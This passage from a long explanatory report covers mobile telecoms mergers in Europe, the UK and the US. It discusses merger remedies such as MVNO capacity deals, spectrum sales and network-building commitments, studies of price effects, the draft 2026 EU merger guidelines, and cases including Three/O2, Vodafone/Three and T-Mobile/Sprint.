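| Hutchison and O2, Ireland | May 2014 | 4 to 3 | Network capacity for two MVNOs, with an option on spectrum | UPC Ireland and Carphone Warehouse |
| Telefónica and E-Plus, Germany | July 2014 | 4 to 3 | Up to 30% of network capacity for MVNOs; spectrum and other assets for a new carrier | Drillisch, now 1&1 |
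| TeliaSonera and Telenor, Denmark | Abandoned, September 2015 | 4 to 3 planned | Not agreed | None |
| Hutchison and Wind, Italy | September 2016 | Stayed at 4 | Spectrum, sites and roaming | Iliad |
| T-Mobile and Tele2, Netherlands | November 2018 | 4 to 3 | None | None |
| Orange and MásMóvil, Spain | February 2024 | 4 to 3, plus Digi | Spectrum and optional roaming | Digi |

The Commission became stricter in 2015 and 2016. TeliaSonera and Telenor withdrew their Danish merger when they couldn't agree on remedies with the Commission, and in Italy the Commission insisted on a new fourth carrier. Many in the industry concluded that the Commission preferred four carriers. Two years later, the Commission cleared the second Dutch merger without conditions. T-Mobile and Tele2 together had only about a quarter of the Dutch market, and their two remaining rivals, KPN and VodafoneZiggo, could both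 bundle mobile service with fixed-line broadband.

### Renting part of the network to virtual operators

An MVNO usually pays its host for each minute or gigabyte its customers use. If it pays €1 per gigabyte, it can't profitably sell data for less, so the host can effectively set a minimum for the MVNO's prices. In Ireland and Germany the Commission tried to solve this by making the merged carrier sell capacity in bulk.

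Under this remedy, the merging companies must sign a contract with at least one MVNO before the merger can close. The MVNO commits to pay a fixed sum for a share of the network's capacity, whether or not it uses it all. An extra gigabyte then costs the MVNO almost nothing until that share is full, so it has a strong reason to cut prices and attract customers.

The MVNO still depends on its host for coverage, network quality and new technology. It also takes a considerable risk, because it owes the money even if few customers sign up. A cautious buyer will therefore ask for a small share, which limits how much it can compete.

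Austria's remedy, two years earlier, was less demanding. Hutchison had to sign up one MVNO before the merger and publish terms on which as many as sixteen could use up to 30 per cent of its network. It also had to offer spectrum, sites and roaming to a new carrier, but none came forward. UPC, the cable company that signed the first contract, didn't launch its mobile service until December 2014, almost two years after the merger.

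A month later the supermarket chain Hofer launched an MVNO called HoT, which attracted far more customers than UPC did. HoT used T-Mobile's network, which the remedy didn't cover. The remedy may still have helped, because once Hutchison had to let MVNOs in, T-Mobile had less to gain from keeping them out. MVNOs could compete for its customers anyway, and by hosting one T-Mobile would at least earn the wholesale revenue. In 2018 T-Mobile bought UPC's Austrian business, so the MVNO that originally took up the remedy now belongs to one of the three carriers.

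In Ireland, the two MVNOs agreed to buy capacity and had an option to acquire spectrum and become carriers themselves, but neither built a network. UPC Ireland, later renamed Virgin Media, entered the mobile market in 2015 but remained small. Carphone Warehouse launched a brand called iD Mobile the same year and closed it in 2018.

### How 1&1 became Germany's fourth carrier

The German remedy eventually produced a fourth carrier. Drillisch, an MVNO, agreed to buy 20 per cent of the merged network's capacity, with an option to increase this to 30 per cent. In 2017 the internet company United Internet combined Drillisch with its own mobile business, 1&1. The combined company spent about €1.1 billion on 70 MHz in Germany's 2019 spectrum auction and used Telefónica's 2014 commitments to obtain national roaming. It launched mobile service on its own network in December 2023, more than nine years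 after the merger.

1&1 had millions of customers before it built its first mast, which made its position much safer than that of Quam, the failed 3G entrant. But its good contract for renting network capacity also gave it less reason to build quickly. The regulator required 1&1 to have 1,000 5G sites by the end of 2022, and it had only a handful. In 2024 it still relied heavily on a competitor's network wherever it had no masts of its own, and it began moving its roaming customers from Telefónica's network to Vodafone's.

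The Commission also had to supervise Telefónica for years after the merger. GVZH Advocates report that in 2019 the Commission formally accused the company of breaching its commitments, the first such case it had brought over a merger remedy.

BEREC, the body that brings together Europe's telecoms regulators, reported in 2018 that offers of spectrum and other assets had failed to attract a new carrier in any of the mergers it reviewed. 1&1 bought its spectrum after that, but it is only a partial exception, because most of the spectrum came from an open government auction that could have taken place without the merger remedy. The remedy helped mainly by giving 1&1 the customers, and later the roaming agreement, that made the purchase worthwhile.

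### Giving a new carrier spectrum, sites and roaming

In Italy the Commission required Hutchison and Wind to create a replacement carrier before they could complete their merger. They had to sell the new carrier low-band and mid-band spectrum, and sell or share several thousand mast sites that it would otherwise have needed years to acquire. They also had to offer it roaming until it had built its own network, as Orange had done for Free in France.

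The buyer, Free's owner Iliad, paid €450 million for the spectrum and launched in Italy in May 2018 with a plan offering unlimited calls and 30 gigabytes of data for €5.99 a month. Vodafone launched a cheap brand, ho. Mobile, within weeks. By the end of 2024 Iliad had more than 11 million mobile customers in Italy.

Iliad had already entered a mobile market as the fourth carrier and could afford early losses, advantages that a new company wouldn't have had. It also had no revenue from expensive plans in Italy to protect. The remedy is therefore good evidence that a large package of assets can create a serious competitor when a capable buyer wants it, but weaker evidence that the Commission could find such a buyer for every merger.

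Spain's remedy was smaller. Orange and MásMóvil agreed to sell Digi 60 MHz of spectrum for €120 million and gave it an option to roam on their network. Digi was already Spain's largest MVNO and had more than five million mobile lines by the end of 2024. It chose instead to stay with Telefónica, its existing host, under a long-term agreement covering roaming and shared masts.

Digi already had customers, which made it likely to remain an effective competitor and so reduced the risk of the remedy. But this also makes the remedy's effect harder to judge, because Digi was growing quickly on a rented network before the merger and might have continued to do so without the spectrum. Whether Spain still has four carriers depends on how much of its own network Digi builds.

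### What happened to prices

Mobile prices were falling across Europe for most of this period, so comparing prices before and after a merger is of little use. Researchers usually compare the change in one country with the change in similar countries that had no merger, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose prices fall by 20 per cent in the comparison countries and by 10 per cent where carriers merged. Prices in the merger country are then 12.5 per cent higher than they would have been without the merger (90/80 = 1.125), even though they fell.

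Economists from the Commission and the Dutch and Austrian authorities used such a comparison to study the mergers of 2006 and 2007. According to GVZH Advocates, they found that after T-Mobile bought Orange in the Netherlands, Dutch prices rose by 10 to 15 per cent relative to prices in the comparison countries. Some of the increase may have come from an earlier merger, in which KPN, the Dutch market leader, bought the smaller carrier Telfort in 2005. A comparison with other countries can't easily separate the effects of two mergers so close together.

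The same economists found no evidence that the Austrian merger of 2006 raised prices. The remedy may have worked by giving Hutchison's young network more spectrum and sites, or losing a carrier may do less harm when four remain than when three do. The study can't show which explanation is right, because Austria had both the remedy and four remaining carriers. Any benefit from the remedy was temporary, because Hutchison later merged with Orange, taking Austria from four carriers to three.

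Austrian authorities published two studies of that second merger in 2016. The telecoms regulator, RTR, estimated that in 2013 and 2014 prices were 50 to 90 per cent higher for smartphone users than they would have been without the merger, and 22 to 31 per cent higher for customers who used no mobile data. The competition authority, BWB, put the increase for private customers at 14 to 20 per cent.

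The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different tariffs. RTR tracked the plans offered to new customers, while BWB also included existing contracts, whose prices change more slowly. If a quarter of customers are on new plans that cost 60 per cent more, and everyone else pays the same as before, the average bill rises by 15 per cent. So both estimates could be right. RTR's estimate is more useful for judging how the carriers changed their pricing, and BWB's is more useful for judging how much customers lost in the first two years.

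RTR's percentages also look large because Austrian prices had been among the lowest in Europe, so an increase of a few euros was a big proportion of the bill. They also reflect more than one change in ownership, since Orange's discount brand, Yesss!, went to the market leader, Telekom Austria, as part of the deal. The carriers spent about €2 billion on spectrum in October 2013, but if Binmore and Klemperer are right about licence fees, that shouldn't have raised prices.

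Prices fell again after UPC and HoT entered the market, so the access remedy probably did some good, but customers waited about two years for the new competition. A 2017 study published by the GSMA, the carriers' trade association, found that Hutchison's 4G coverage and speeds improved faster than they would have without the merger. Comparing prices for a fixed amount of calls and data leaves out this benefit. It would offset the harm only if customers valued the better service more than the extra money they paid.

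BEREC's 2018 study compared Austria, Ireland and Germany with countries that had no merger. It found signs of higher prices for new customers in all three, although the results varied with how much people used their phones. The study covered the years before 1&1 had its own network, so it tested the German remedy only as a way of strengthening an MVNO.

In Italy, a comparison of prices before and after 2018 measures the effect of Iliad's entry as well as the merger. Iliad brought the number of carriers back to four, so prices should have changed little if competition depended only on that number. Iliad's opening offer suggests that the identity of the fourth carrier mattered too. Hutchison had been a low-price competitor in Italy for years, but Iliad had a stronger reason to undercut everyone because it started with no customers.

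### The 2026 merger guidelines

The carriers have long argued that these price studies miss the main benefit of mergers, greater investment. Consultants complain in a GSMA report (2026) that competition authorities rely on static models of short-term price effects. The Commission partly met this objection in its draft *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), released on 30 April.

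The guidelines explain how the Commission applies the SIEC test but don't change the test itself. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said, "We don't change the regulation, but we evolve in the way we read it," according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation* (2026). *The proposed refresh of EU merger control* (Meyring, Hoolihan and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials were already using the new approach in live cases.

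The draft is more favourable to scale than the old guidelines. In a passage quoted by ION Analytics, the Commission recognises that mergers can help firms reach the size they need in "certain global industries with high capital intensity". The draft is most favourable to mergers between firms from different member states whose businesses hardly overlap. A four-to-three merger within one country is nearly the opposite case, because the companies compete for the same customers.

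Companies can also present a "theory of benefit", a counterpart to the theory of harm that the Commission must set out when it objects to a deal. They must explain how the merger would lower prices or increase output, quality or innovation, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Efficiencies in the Draft EU Merger Guidelines*. The benefits can include investment that takes years to complete.

The draft keeps three conditions for accepting such benefits: the companies must show that the benefit is verifiable, that it depends on the merger, and that consumers will share in it. The second is particularly hard for carriers to meet because they can save a good deal by sharing masts without merging, and only savings beyond that count. The third is harder to meet with savings in fixed costs, which don't necessarily lower prices, although they may make it worthwhile to build a network in places where it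 would otherwise lose money.

Investment can also count against a merger. The EU's draft merger guidelines treat the loss of rivalry in investment as a possible harm, particularly in energy and telecoms, according to Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU’s draft merger guidelines*. Two carriers may each upgrade their networks to avoid losing customers to the other. If they merge, they lose that reason to invest, even though the merged company has more money to spend.

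### The carriers' case and the consumers' case

Connect Europe and the GSMA (2026), which represent the carriers, welcomed the draft but want it to go further. They object to the emphasis on global industries, because customers choose among the networks in their own country. A carrier with customers in ten countries still has to pay for masts in each. They also want the Commission to look more than three or four years ahead, because network investment may take eight to ten years to have its full effect.

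The number of years over which a merger's effects are counted can decide a case. Suppose a merger immediately raises a customer's prices by €24 a year, and from the fifth year brings better service worth €48 a year. After four years the customer has lost €96 and gained nothing. After ten years the customer has lost €240 and gained €288. But if the better service has only a three-in-four chance of arriving, the expected ten-year gain falls to €216, less than the loss. Giving less weight to later years would make the merger look worse still.

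The carriers' strongest complaint is that the draft holds them to a stricter standard of proof than the Commission. The Commission doesn't always have to quantify harm to consumers, while the companies generally have to quantify the benefits or at least show their order of magnitude. Connect Europe and the GSMA want the same standard for both. One reason for some difference is that the companies know far more than the Commission about their own costs and investment plans.

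Advocates of larger European carriers cite figures from CTIA, the US wireless industry association, that put wireless investment per person in 2024 at 2.5 times the EU level in the United States. This gap is poor evidence about the effects of mergers, because Americans also pay more for mobile service and a less densely populated country needs more masts per person.

ERT, a lobby group of large European companies, argues that the Commission can't consistently aim both to reduce fragmentation and to protect competition in investment, because less fragmentation means fewer competitors (ERT, 2026). This is true of a merger within one country, but less true of a merger between carriers in different countries, which can create a larger company without removing a network from either market.

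By contrast, BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in its *Review of the EU Merger Guidelines* (2026) that price increases are immediate and measurable, while promises of investment are uncertain and hard to check. In its example, two carriers claim that their merger will speed up 5G investment. Officials would have to weigh a price rise now against possible benefits years later, with no clear rule for doing so, and the carriers would have more money to spend on making their case.

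BEUC proposes that the Commission ignore the claimed benefits unless the companies turn such promises into binding commitments, with monitoring and serious penalties. This would test how far the companies believe their own forecasts. But a carrier could meet a fixed investment target by building what it would have built anyway, and demand or technology may change before the work is finished.

The carriers also want the Commission to drop presumptions of harm based on market shares and concentration. BEUC thinks the draft is too weak on this point and wants the Commission to presume harm in highly concentrated markets unless the merging companies prove otherwise. Canada adopted a similar rule in 2024.

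A study of almost 4,000 mergers that the Commission had cleared since 1990, which it published in September 2026, gives BEUC some support. Barbini and Renié (2026), in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, a BEUC blog post, report that patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 18 per cent over the five years after a merger, while markups and profits rose by about 3 to 5 per cent. Both changes affected the merging firms and their competitors.

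These are averages across all industries, and patents are a poor measure for carriers, which improve their service mostly by buying equipment and building masts. Equipment makers hold many of the patents. The study is evidence against the claim that EU merger control has generally been too strict, but it can't show whether a particular four-to-three merger reduced investment.

BEUC's *Strengthening EU merger control* (2026) also notes that Spain and Portugal, where BEUC considers telecoms markets more competitive, have more fibre coverage than Belgium and Germany. That is a fair reply to the claim that competition prevents investment. But fibre is a fixed-line technology, and countries differ in how easily companies can reuse ducts or run cables along buildings, so the comparison is little help in judging the right number of mobile carriers.

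The Commission planned some changes before adopting the guidelines. According to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*, its top competition official promised more clarity in September, including on how improvements in environmental resilience could help a merger win approval. In early December 2026 Newmoney's *Η ΕΕ αλλάζει τους κανόνες των συγχωνεύσεων*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission would probably adopt the guidelines the following week. According to the article, companies would probably have more room to argue for a merger's benefits but still have to show that those benefits would reach the customers the merger might harm.

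### Malta's proposed merger from three to two

One of the next mobile mergers for regulators to consider would reduce the number of carriers from three to two. On 16 September 2026 the Maltese carrier Melita announced that it would buy its rival Epic, which would leave GO as the only other national network. The Shift News' *Melita* (2026) gives market shares for March 2025 of 42.2 per cent for Epic, 35.4 per cent for GO and 22.4 per cent for Melita. On those figures, the merger would raise Malta's HHI from about 3,540 to 5,430.

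The two businesses had tried to merge in 2017, when Epic was still Vodafone Malta. The Maltese competition authority opened an in-depth investigation, and the companies gave up because they couldn't meet its requirements. GVZH Advocates know of no Commission decision approving a merger that left an EU country with only two mobile networks.

Malta has one of the stronger cases for fewer networks, because each carrier must spread its fixed costs over little more than half a million people. But the risk to customers is also greater, since in the basic Cournot model, going from three carriers to two raises the price more than twice as much as going from four to three. It may also be hard to attract a remedy taker to a small market that could replace Epic as a network owner.

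Melita and Epic say they could invest faster together than either could alone. They haven't announced how much they would spend or by when, or what would happen to customers' prices. Epic also sells home broadband, and in January 2026 Malta's communications authority found that Epic's entry into that market had put pressure on both Melita and GO. The merger could therefore remove a competitor in broadband as well.

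## Two opposite decisions on the UK's fourth carrier

All five winners of Britain's 3G auction in 2000 were still running networks nine years later, some under new names. One-2-One had become T-Mobile, and BT's Cellnet had become O2, which Telefónica of Spain now owned. The smallest was Three, which Hutchison had built on the licence reserved for a newcomer. Regulators later ruled on two proposed mergers between Three and a larger rival. The European Commission blocked the first in 2016, and the UK's competition agency approved the second in 2024.

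### From five carriers to four

In 2009 the owners of T-Mobile and Orange agreed to combine their British businesses. The Commission cleared the merger in March 2010. One of its main concerns was the effect on Three, which shared a 3G network with T-Mobile. Once T-Mobile also had Orange's network, it would need the sharing arrangement less, and Three could have lost much of its coverage. The companies agreed to strengthen Three's rights under the sharing agreement and to sell 30 MHz of spectrum, which Three later bought. The merged company became EE, and BT acquired it in January 2016.

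The telecoms regulator, Ofcom, wanted to keep the four remaining carriers. In its 2013 4G auction, it reserved some spectrum for a fourth carrier, and Three bought a low-band block for £225 million.

### The Commission blocks Three and O2

In 2015 Hutchison, Three's owner, agreed to buy O2 for £10.25 billion, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU competition authority blocks proposed merger between Three and O2*. O2 was the second largest carrier and Three the fourth. Together they would have been the largest, with only Vodafone and EE as competitors. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's antitrust agency, asked to take over the case, but the European Commission kept it.

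The Commission prohibited the merger on 11 May 2016. It expected the loss of Three to raise prices and to leave MVNOs with fewer networks willing to host them. Another concern was specific to Britain, where Three shared masts and equipment with EE, and O2 shared with Vodafone. The merged company would have been part of both sharing arrangements and known a good deal about both rivals' plans. It could also have harmed one of them by neglecting a shared network. For example, if it had moved most of its customers onto the network it shared with EE, it would have had little reason to pay for upgrades to the one it shared with Vodafone.

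Hutchison offered remedies that would mostly have helped MVNOs. The Commission concluded that these would not create viable competitors independent of the merged company, according to Willkie's *Prohibition of Hutchison's proposed acquisition of Telefónica's O2* (2016). The remedies also left the network-sharing problem unsolved, according to the Associated Press's *EU regulator blocks takeover of UK mobile phone operator O2* (2016). The Commission blocked the deal even though Hutchison had publicly promised to invest £5 billion over five years and freeze prices for the same period.

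The British authorities agreed with the Commission. According to a summary published with the European Commission (2016) press release, Ofcom had lobbied against the merger, arguing that a market with three carriers would inevitably have higher prices. The CMA had called the proposed remedies "materially deficient", according to Macfarlanes' *Three is the magic number*.

### The CK Telecoms judgments

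Hutchison challenged the prohibition through its subsidiary CK Telecoms, and in May 2020 the EU's General Court annulled it. The court required the Commission to show a "strong probability" of harm, a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". Under that standard, the Commission might no longer be able to block a merger it thought had a 60 per cent chance of seriously harming competition.

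The General Court also narrowed the meaning of "important competitive force". The Commission's guidelines used the term for a firm that influences competition more than its market share would suggest. The court thought that almost any carrier in a market of four could fit that description. It wanted evidence that Three stood out from its rivals, for instance by competing especially hard on price, and proof that Three and O2 were particularly close competitors.

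In July 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set that judgment aside. *Highest EU Court Reinforces Merger Control in Telco Sector and Beyond* (Bavasso, Buckland and Tagliavini, 2023) reports that the court confirmed "more likely than not" as the standard of proof. The court also held that a firm can be an important competitive force without being unusually aggressive on price.

The merging companies also don't have to be each other's closest rivals, according to Clifford Chance's *The EU Court of Justice's CK Telecoms Judgment* (2023). This makes economic sense because merging with O2 would make price rises more profitable for Three even if more of its departing customers went to EE than to O2.

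The two courts also disagreed about cost savings. The General Court had said that the Commission should include the ordinary savings that any merger brings in its price forecasts. The Court of Justice held that the Commission can't presume such savings. The companies have to prove them, but only on the balance of probabilities, as Copenhagen Economics' *CK Telecom Judgement* points out. This partly supports the carriers' current demand that the Commission hold benefits and harms to the same standard.

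White & Case's *EU Court of Justice in CK Telecoms sides with the European Commission* predicted that the ruling would dampen carriers' hopes for more mergers within one country. But Chillin'Competition's *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023) argued that the court had mostly restored the law as lawyers already understood it. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court, but by then the merger had long been abandoned. O2 had combined with the cable company Virgin Media in 2021 to form Virgin Media O2.

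### Three on its own

By 2020 some independent tests ranked Three's network the worst of the four. Three then began a large investment programme, helped by having a lot of spectrum suited to 5G, much of which came with a small broadband company it bought in 2017. By 2024 Three had the fastest 5G where it offered it, and its network was level with Vodafone's on several measures, according to the CMA's *Summary of final report*.

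For its 2018 auction, Ofcom had meanwhile capped each carrier's share of mobile spectrum at 37 per cent. The carrier Three asked the courts to impose a limit of 30 per cent and lost. Only the lower limit would have required at least four carriers.

Three also remained a real competitor for customers. Three and Vodafone gained revenue share between 2020 and 2023, while EE and O2 lost it. Three was particularly strong in unlimited data plans, and the average user's monthly data use rose from 2.6 gigabytes in 2017 to 9.9 in 2023. But having four carriers didn't hold down every price, since by 2023 all four were writing annual increases of inflation plus 3.9 per cent into many contracts.

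Three's finances are harder to judge. Assembly Research noted in a submission to the CMA that Three and Vodafone both said they were too small and earned less than their cost of capital, the return investors could expect elsewhere at similar risk. But a low return on past investment doesn't prove that the next investment will lose money. The CMA examined both companies' business plans and concluded that without a merger they would continue to invest and compete in much the same way.

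Three survived for another nine years after the 2016 decision and ended them with a much better network, which gives the decision some support. But the benefits of independence came slowly for customers who had poor connections in 2020, and we can't tell from this record whether Three and O2 would have built something better together.

### What the CMA expected to happen to prices

Vodafone and Hutchison agreed in June 2023 to merge their British carriers. Britain had left the EU, so this time the CMA reviewed the deal. It had to decide whether a substantial lessening of competition was more likely than not, much the same standard that the Court of Justice restored in July 2023.

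The CMA first estimated the upward pricing pressure from the merger as a percentage of each carrier's prices. The results ranged from 5 to 20 per cent for Three and from 0 to 10 per cent for Vodafone, depending on the method.

It then simulated where prices would settle after customers and rivals reacted. In the simulation, Three's prices rose by 5.5 per cent and Vodafone's by 2.6 per cent, costing customers across the market about £216 million a year. That is about £2.40 a year for each of the nearly 90 million mobile subscriptions. Even if Vodafone's and Three's 27 million subscribers bore the whole cost, it would be £8 each.

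These sums are far below the rise in bills of up to £300 a year that a trade union warned of, according to Pearson's *The merger of Vodafone and Three*. But the CMA thought its own figure could be too low. The figure left out the effect of worse wholesale terms for MVNOs, and methods that counted a customer's long-term value to a carrier suggested materially greater harm.

The companies' model instead predicted that better networks would benefit the market by £1.8 billion a year, but the CMA gave it no weight. In a survey, 76 per cent of customers said they wouldn't pay more for a faster connection, and 59 per cent wouldn't pay more for a more reliable one. But at least 60 per cent of each company's customers would switch if their network became slightly less reliable. People seem to expect the basic price to include decent coverage, so a better network would help them most if it didn't raise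 their bills.

### A promise to build as the main remedy

The CMA concluded that the merger was likely to harm competition in the retail and wholesale markets. It also saw no scope for a new carrier to enter, because of the cost and the lack of spectrum. It could have prohibited the deal on those findings, but in December 2024 it cleared the merger on condition that the companies carry out their own investment plan.

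The case for the plan is that a merged network would have more capacity than the two separate ones. Capacity depends roughly on the amount of spectrum multiplied by the number of masts that use it. Suppose each of two carriers has 18,500 masts and 100 MHz. Their separate networks have a total capacity of 37,000 × 100, or 3.7 million units. A merged carrier with 26,000 masts, each using 200 MHz, has 5.2 million, about 40 per cent more from 30 per cent fewer masts. Real networks are more complicated, but Ford's argument that larger blocks of spectrum are more productive follows the same logic. A carrier with spare capacity can serve another customer at little cost, so it has more reason to cut prices.

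However, the merged company could also save money by closing more masts. In the example, it would need only 18,500 to match the old capacity and could choose whether to keep any more. The CMA believed the companies could deliver their plan but doubted that they would want to complete it, particularly in places with little traffic. A binding commitment requires them to complete it.

The CMA's *Final Undertakings* require the companies to have a single network with a minimum number of sites within eight years. The CMA has published that minimum only as a range, 25,000 to 30,000. The companies must also equip each site to one of three standards, with 94.8, 214.8 or 414.8 MHz in use, so they can't meet the target with barely equipped masts. There are targets for the third, fifth and eighth years after completion, and the obligation continues beyond the eighth year if the companies haven't met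 them all.

Under a separate agreement, Virgin Media O2 gets some of the merged company's spectrum and access to more sites. The CMA expected this to put extra pressure on EE. Unlike the remedies in Italy or Germany, the agreement helps an existing carrier, so it doesn't replace the one lost in the merger.

### Protection for the first three years

The new network would take years to build, but prices could rise immediately. The CMA therefore required the companies to keep selected mobile plans at capped prices, including some sold under their cheaper brands. They must also offer MVNOs preset wholesale prices and let existing MVNO customers renew on their current terms. Both protections last at least three years, and longer if the merged company misses its third-year target for building the network.

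A price cap is an imperfect substitute for competition because it only prevents the existing offer from getting worse, whereas rivals might have offered customers more data for the same money if their usage grew each year. The protections could also end in 2028, when the CMA expects the company to have finished only 40 to 50 per cent of its sites. The CMA thought customers would already notice the improvement by then and competitors would have responded.

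Different regulators enforce different parts of the package:

| Commitment | Duration | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Build the joint network | Eight years, or until complete | Ofcom, through a licence condition, with the CMA as backup |
| Keep selected retail plans at capped prices | At least three years | CMA |
| Offer preset terms to MVNOs | At least three years | CMA, with independent adjudicators for disputes |

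Ofcom will normally act first if the company falls behind on the network, according to the CMA and Ofcom's *Joint statement regarding the respective roles of Ofcom and the CMA*. The company pays an independent trustee to check its data and report to the CMA every four months. Anyone who loses money because of a breach can also sue.

Clifford Chance's *CMA Clears Vodafone/Three UK Merger* (2024) puts the maximum fines at about £4.2 billion, a much more serious threat than the C$200 million Videotron could be fined at most for missing its price target in Canada. But a fine wouldn't bring back the fourth carrier, because no regulator could easily separate the two businesses once the merged company has dismantled thousands of duplicate masts and moved customers onto one network.

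Vodafone and CK Hutchison had argued against selling off assets and proposed the licence condition themselves in their *Parties response to the notice of possible remedies* (2024). Their approach meets BEUC's demand that promises of investment be binding, monitored and backed by serious penalties. The CMA also found that the plan went markedly beyond what each company would have built alone.

Critics doubt that a competition authority should supervise a construction programme. Akin Gump's *Merging Networks, Diverging Practices* calls the decision a gamble, and a marked departure from the CMA's usual scepticism about remedies that control a company's conduct. The CMA replies that it isn't controlling the outcome. It expects the extra capacity to give the company its own reasons to compete, after which it can remove the caps. That is plausible if all three carriers have capacity to fill, but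 less so if they find they earn more by not pursuing each other's customers, as France's three carriers may have done before Free arrived.

### Progress to late 2026

The merger closed on 31 May 2025 and created VodafoneThree. By the end of the year it had modernised more than 8,000 sites, and seven million Three and SMARTY customers had 4G speeds up to 40 per cent faster, according to company figures in Mobile News' *Vodafone contract base shrinks by 73,000 after purge on low-value SIMS*. Much of the early gain came from letting each network's customers use the other's masts. Modernising 8,000 sites looks like good progress on a network of about 26,000, but a modernised site doesn't necessarily meet the standards in the undertakings.

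Independent tests from October to December 2025 gave less favourable results. Opensignal, which collects data from users' phones, gave EE 11 of its 15 awards, as TelecomTV's *EE holds UK mobile experience bragging rights* reported. Three still had the fastest 5G, and Vodafone won no awards. The tests came only a few months into an eight-year programme, though, and Three's lead in 5G predated the merger. In July 2026 the consultancy Frontier Economics published a favourable report on the first year. *New Report Shows Network Benefits of the Vodafone and Three UK Merger* (Jackson, 2026) put the word "independent" in quotation marks when describing that report.

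Vodafone bought Hutchison's 49 per cent stake for £4.3 billion in July 2026. Hutchison had signed the undertakings, but they bound it only while it had control, so Vodafone and the merged company now carry the obligations. In October Vodafone raised its target for annual savings from £700 million to £1 billion by 2031–32, according to LBC's *VodafoneThree accelerates cost cutting to reach £1bn by 2032*. It plans to cut masts from around 37,000 to about 26,000.

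Those savings would be more than four times the CMA's estimate of the annual harm to customers. A regulator that counted gains to firms and customers equally might approve the merger on that basis alone. But customers benefit only if competition forces Vodafone to pass on some of the savings, and Vodafone has told investors it expects free cash flow from the British business to more than triple.

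There is little evidence yet of how the merger has affected prices. VodafoneThree's mobile service revenue fell 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, excluding the effect of adding Three's customers. Virgin Media O2's consumer mobile revenue fell 3.7 per cent in the year to early 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *First-quarter revenues fall but VMO2 sees brighter prospects for fiscal year*. These declines don't suggest a large general price rise, but revenue also falls when customers leave or choose smaller plans. In October 2025 O2 told customers that their next annual increase would be £2.50 a month instead of £1.80. Weaker competition could encourage such a change, but it may have had other causes. While the price caps remain, VodafoneThree's own prices can't show what it would charge without them.

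### Different facts or a different view of investment?

Some of the facts had changed by 2024. Three and O2 would have formed the largest carrier, while Vodafone and Three were the third and fourth largest. The later merger also left two strong rivals that could bundle mobile service with their own fixed-line broadband, and one of them received spectrum as part of the deal. The Commission had put the combined share of Three and O2 at 40 to 50 per cent, whereas Vodafone and Three together had about 30 per cent of subscriptions. These figures exaggerate the difference because the higher one included customers of MVNOs that used the two networks.

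5G also strengthened the argument for a merger, because carriers had to pay for new equipment without knowing whether customers would pay more for the service. But weak finances can't explain the clearance, since the CMA rejected the claim that Vodafone and Three were too small to keep competing. It still expected higher prices and found that the merger would harm competition unless the companies accepted remedies.

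The Commission and the CMA treated network sharing differently, although the facts were similar. VodafoneThree, like the merged company the Commission had blocked, would belong to both sharing arrangements. The CMA decided that VodafoneThree would learn too little about EE's plans, and too late, to weaken anyone's investment. It also relied on safeguards for Virgin Media O2's information and on that company's new agreement with VodafoneThree.

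The remedy changed most. In 2016 the authorities wanted a new independent competitor and judged that renting capacity to MVNOs wouldn't provide one. In 2024 the CMA accepted that there would be no fourth carrier and relied on the remaining three to compete harder with better networks. Hutchison's earlier promise of £5 billion was far less detailed than the later offer, but even a more precise promise could succeed only with an authority willing to accept investment in place of a competitor.

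The CMA had supported the prohibition in 2016, so a change of institution doesn't explain this willingness. Ofcom had already changed its position in 2022, when it said its view of a merger would depend on the circumstances and not just on the number of carriers. Akin Gump suggests that the government's growth agenda may also have influenced the CMA. Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised investors less red tape in October 2024, between the CMA's provisional findings against the merger and its decision to clear it. The timing fits that suggestion, but the CMA had also received a detailed plan that it could make binding, which would have been a reason to reconsider under any government.

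## T-Mobile–Sprint and the attempt to create a replacement carrier

American regulators also reached opposite decisions about a fourth carrier. In 2011 the Department of Justice sued to stop AT&T from buying T-Mobile, then the smallest of the four national carriers. In 2019 it let T-Mobile buy Sprint, on condition that the satellite-television company Dish became the new fourth carrier. Dish built a network but closed it in 2025 and agreed to sell most of its spectrum.

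### The merger that failed in 2011

In March 2011, AT&T agreed to pay Deutsche Telekom $39 billion for T-Mobile. The deal would have made AT&T the largest carrier and left Verizon and Sprint as its only national rivals. The Department of Justice sued to block it in August, arguing that T-Mobile's low prices put competitive pressure on the other three. The FCC's staff published a report critical of the deal in November, and AT&T abandoned it the following month.

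AT&T had promised compensation if the deal fell through, so Deutsche Telekom received $3 billion in cash, and T-Mobile got spectrum in 128 local markets and a roaming agreement for at least seven years. In 2013 T-Mobile merged with a smaller carrier, MetroPCS, and stopped tying customers to two-year contracts. It grew from about 33 million customers at the end of 2011 to 86 million at the end of 2019. About nine million of the added customers came from MetroPCS.

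AT&T had argued that T-Mobile lacked the spectrum for a good 4G network and was declining anyway. T-Mobile's recovery is a reason to be skeptical of such forecasts. But AT&T's payment supplied some of the missing spectrum, so we don't know how well T-Mobile would have done without it.

Sprint also stayed independent but did much worse. Its owner, SoftBank of Japan, wanted to merge it with T-Mobile in 2014 but dropped the plan because regulators opposed it. Sprint then cut prices to win customers, spent too little on its network and fell to fourth place behind T-Mobile.

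### What the government expected from T-Mobile and Sprint

T-Mobile and Sprint tried again to merge in April 2018, in a deal worth about $26 billion. In July 2019 the Department of Justice filed a complaint in which it alleged that the merger would cost customers billions of dollars a year, and it settled the case the same day.

Under the Tunney Act, a judge must decide whether such a settlement is in the public interest, after anyone who wishes to comment has had the chance. In *Economists’ Tunney Act Comments on the DOJ’s Proposed Remedy*, Economides, Kwoka and five other economists, who said they were unpaid, urged the court to reject this one. They calculated that T-Mobile and Sprint together had 53 per cent of prepaid connections, which customers pay for monthly in advance. The merger would raise the HHI in that part of the market by at least 808 points, to 3,688, even if Dish counted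 as a full competitor.

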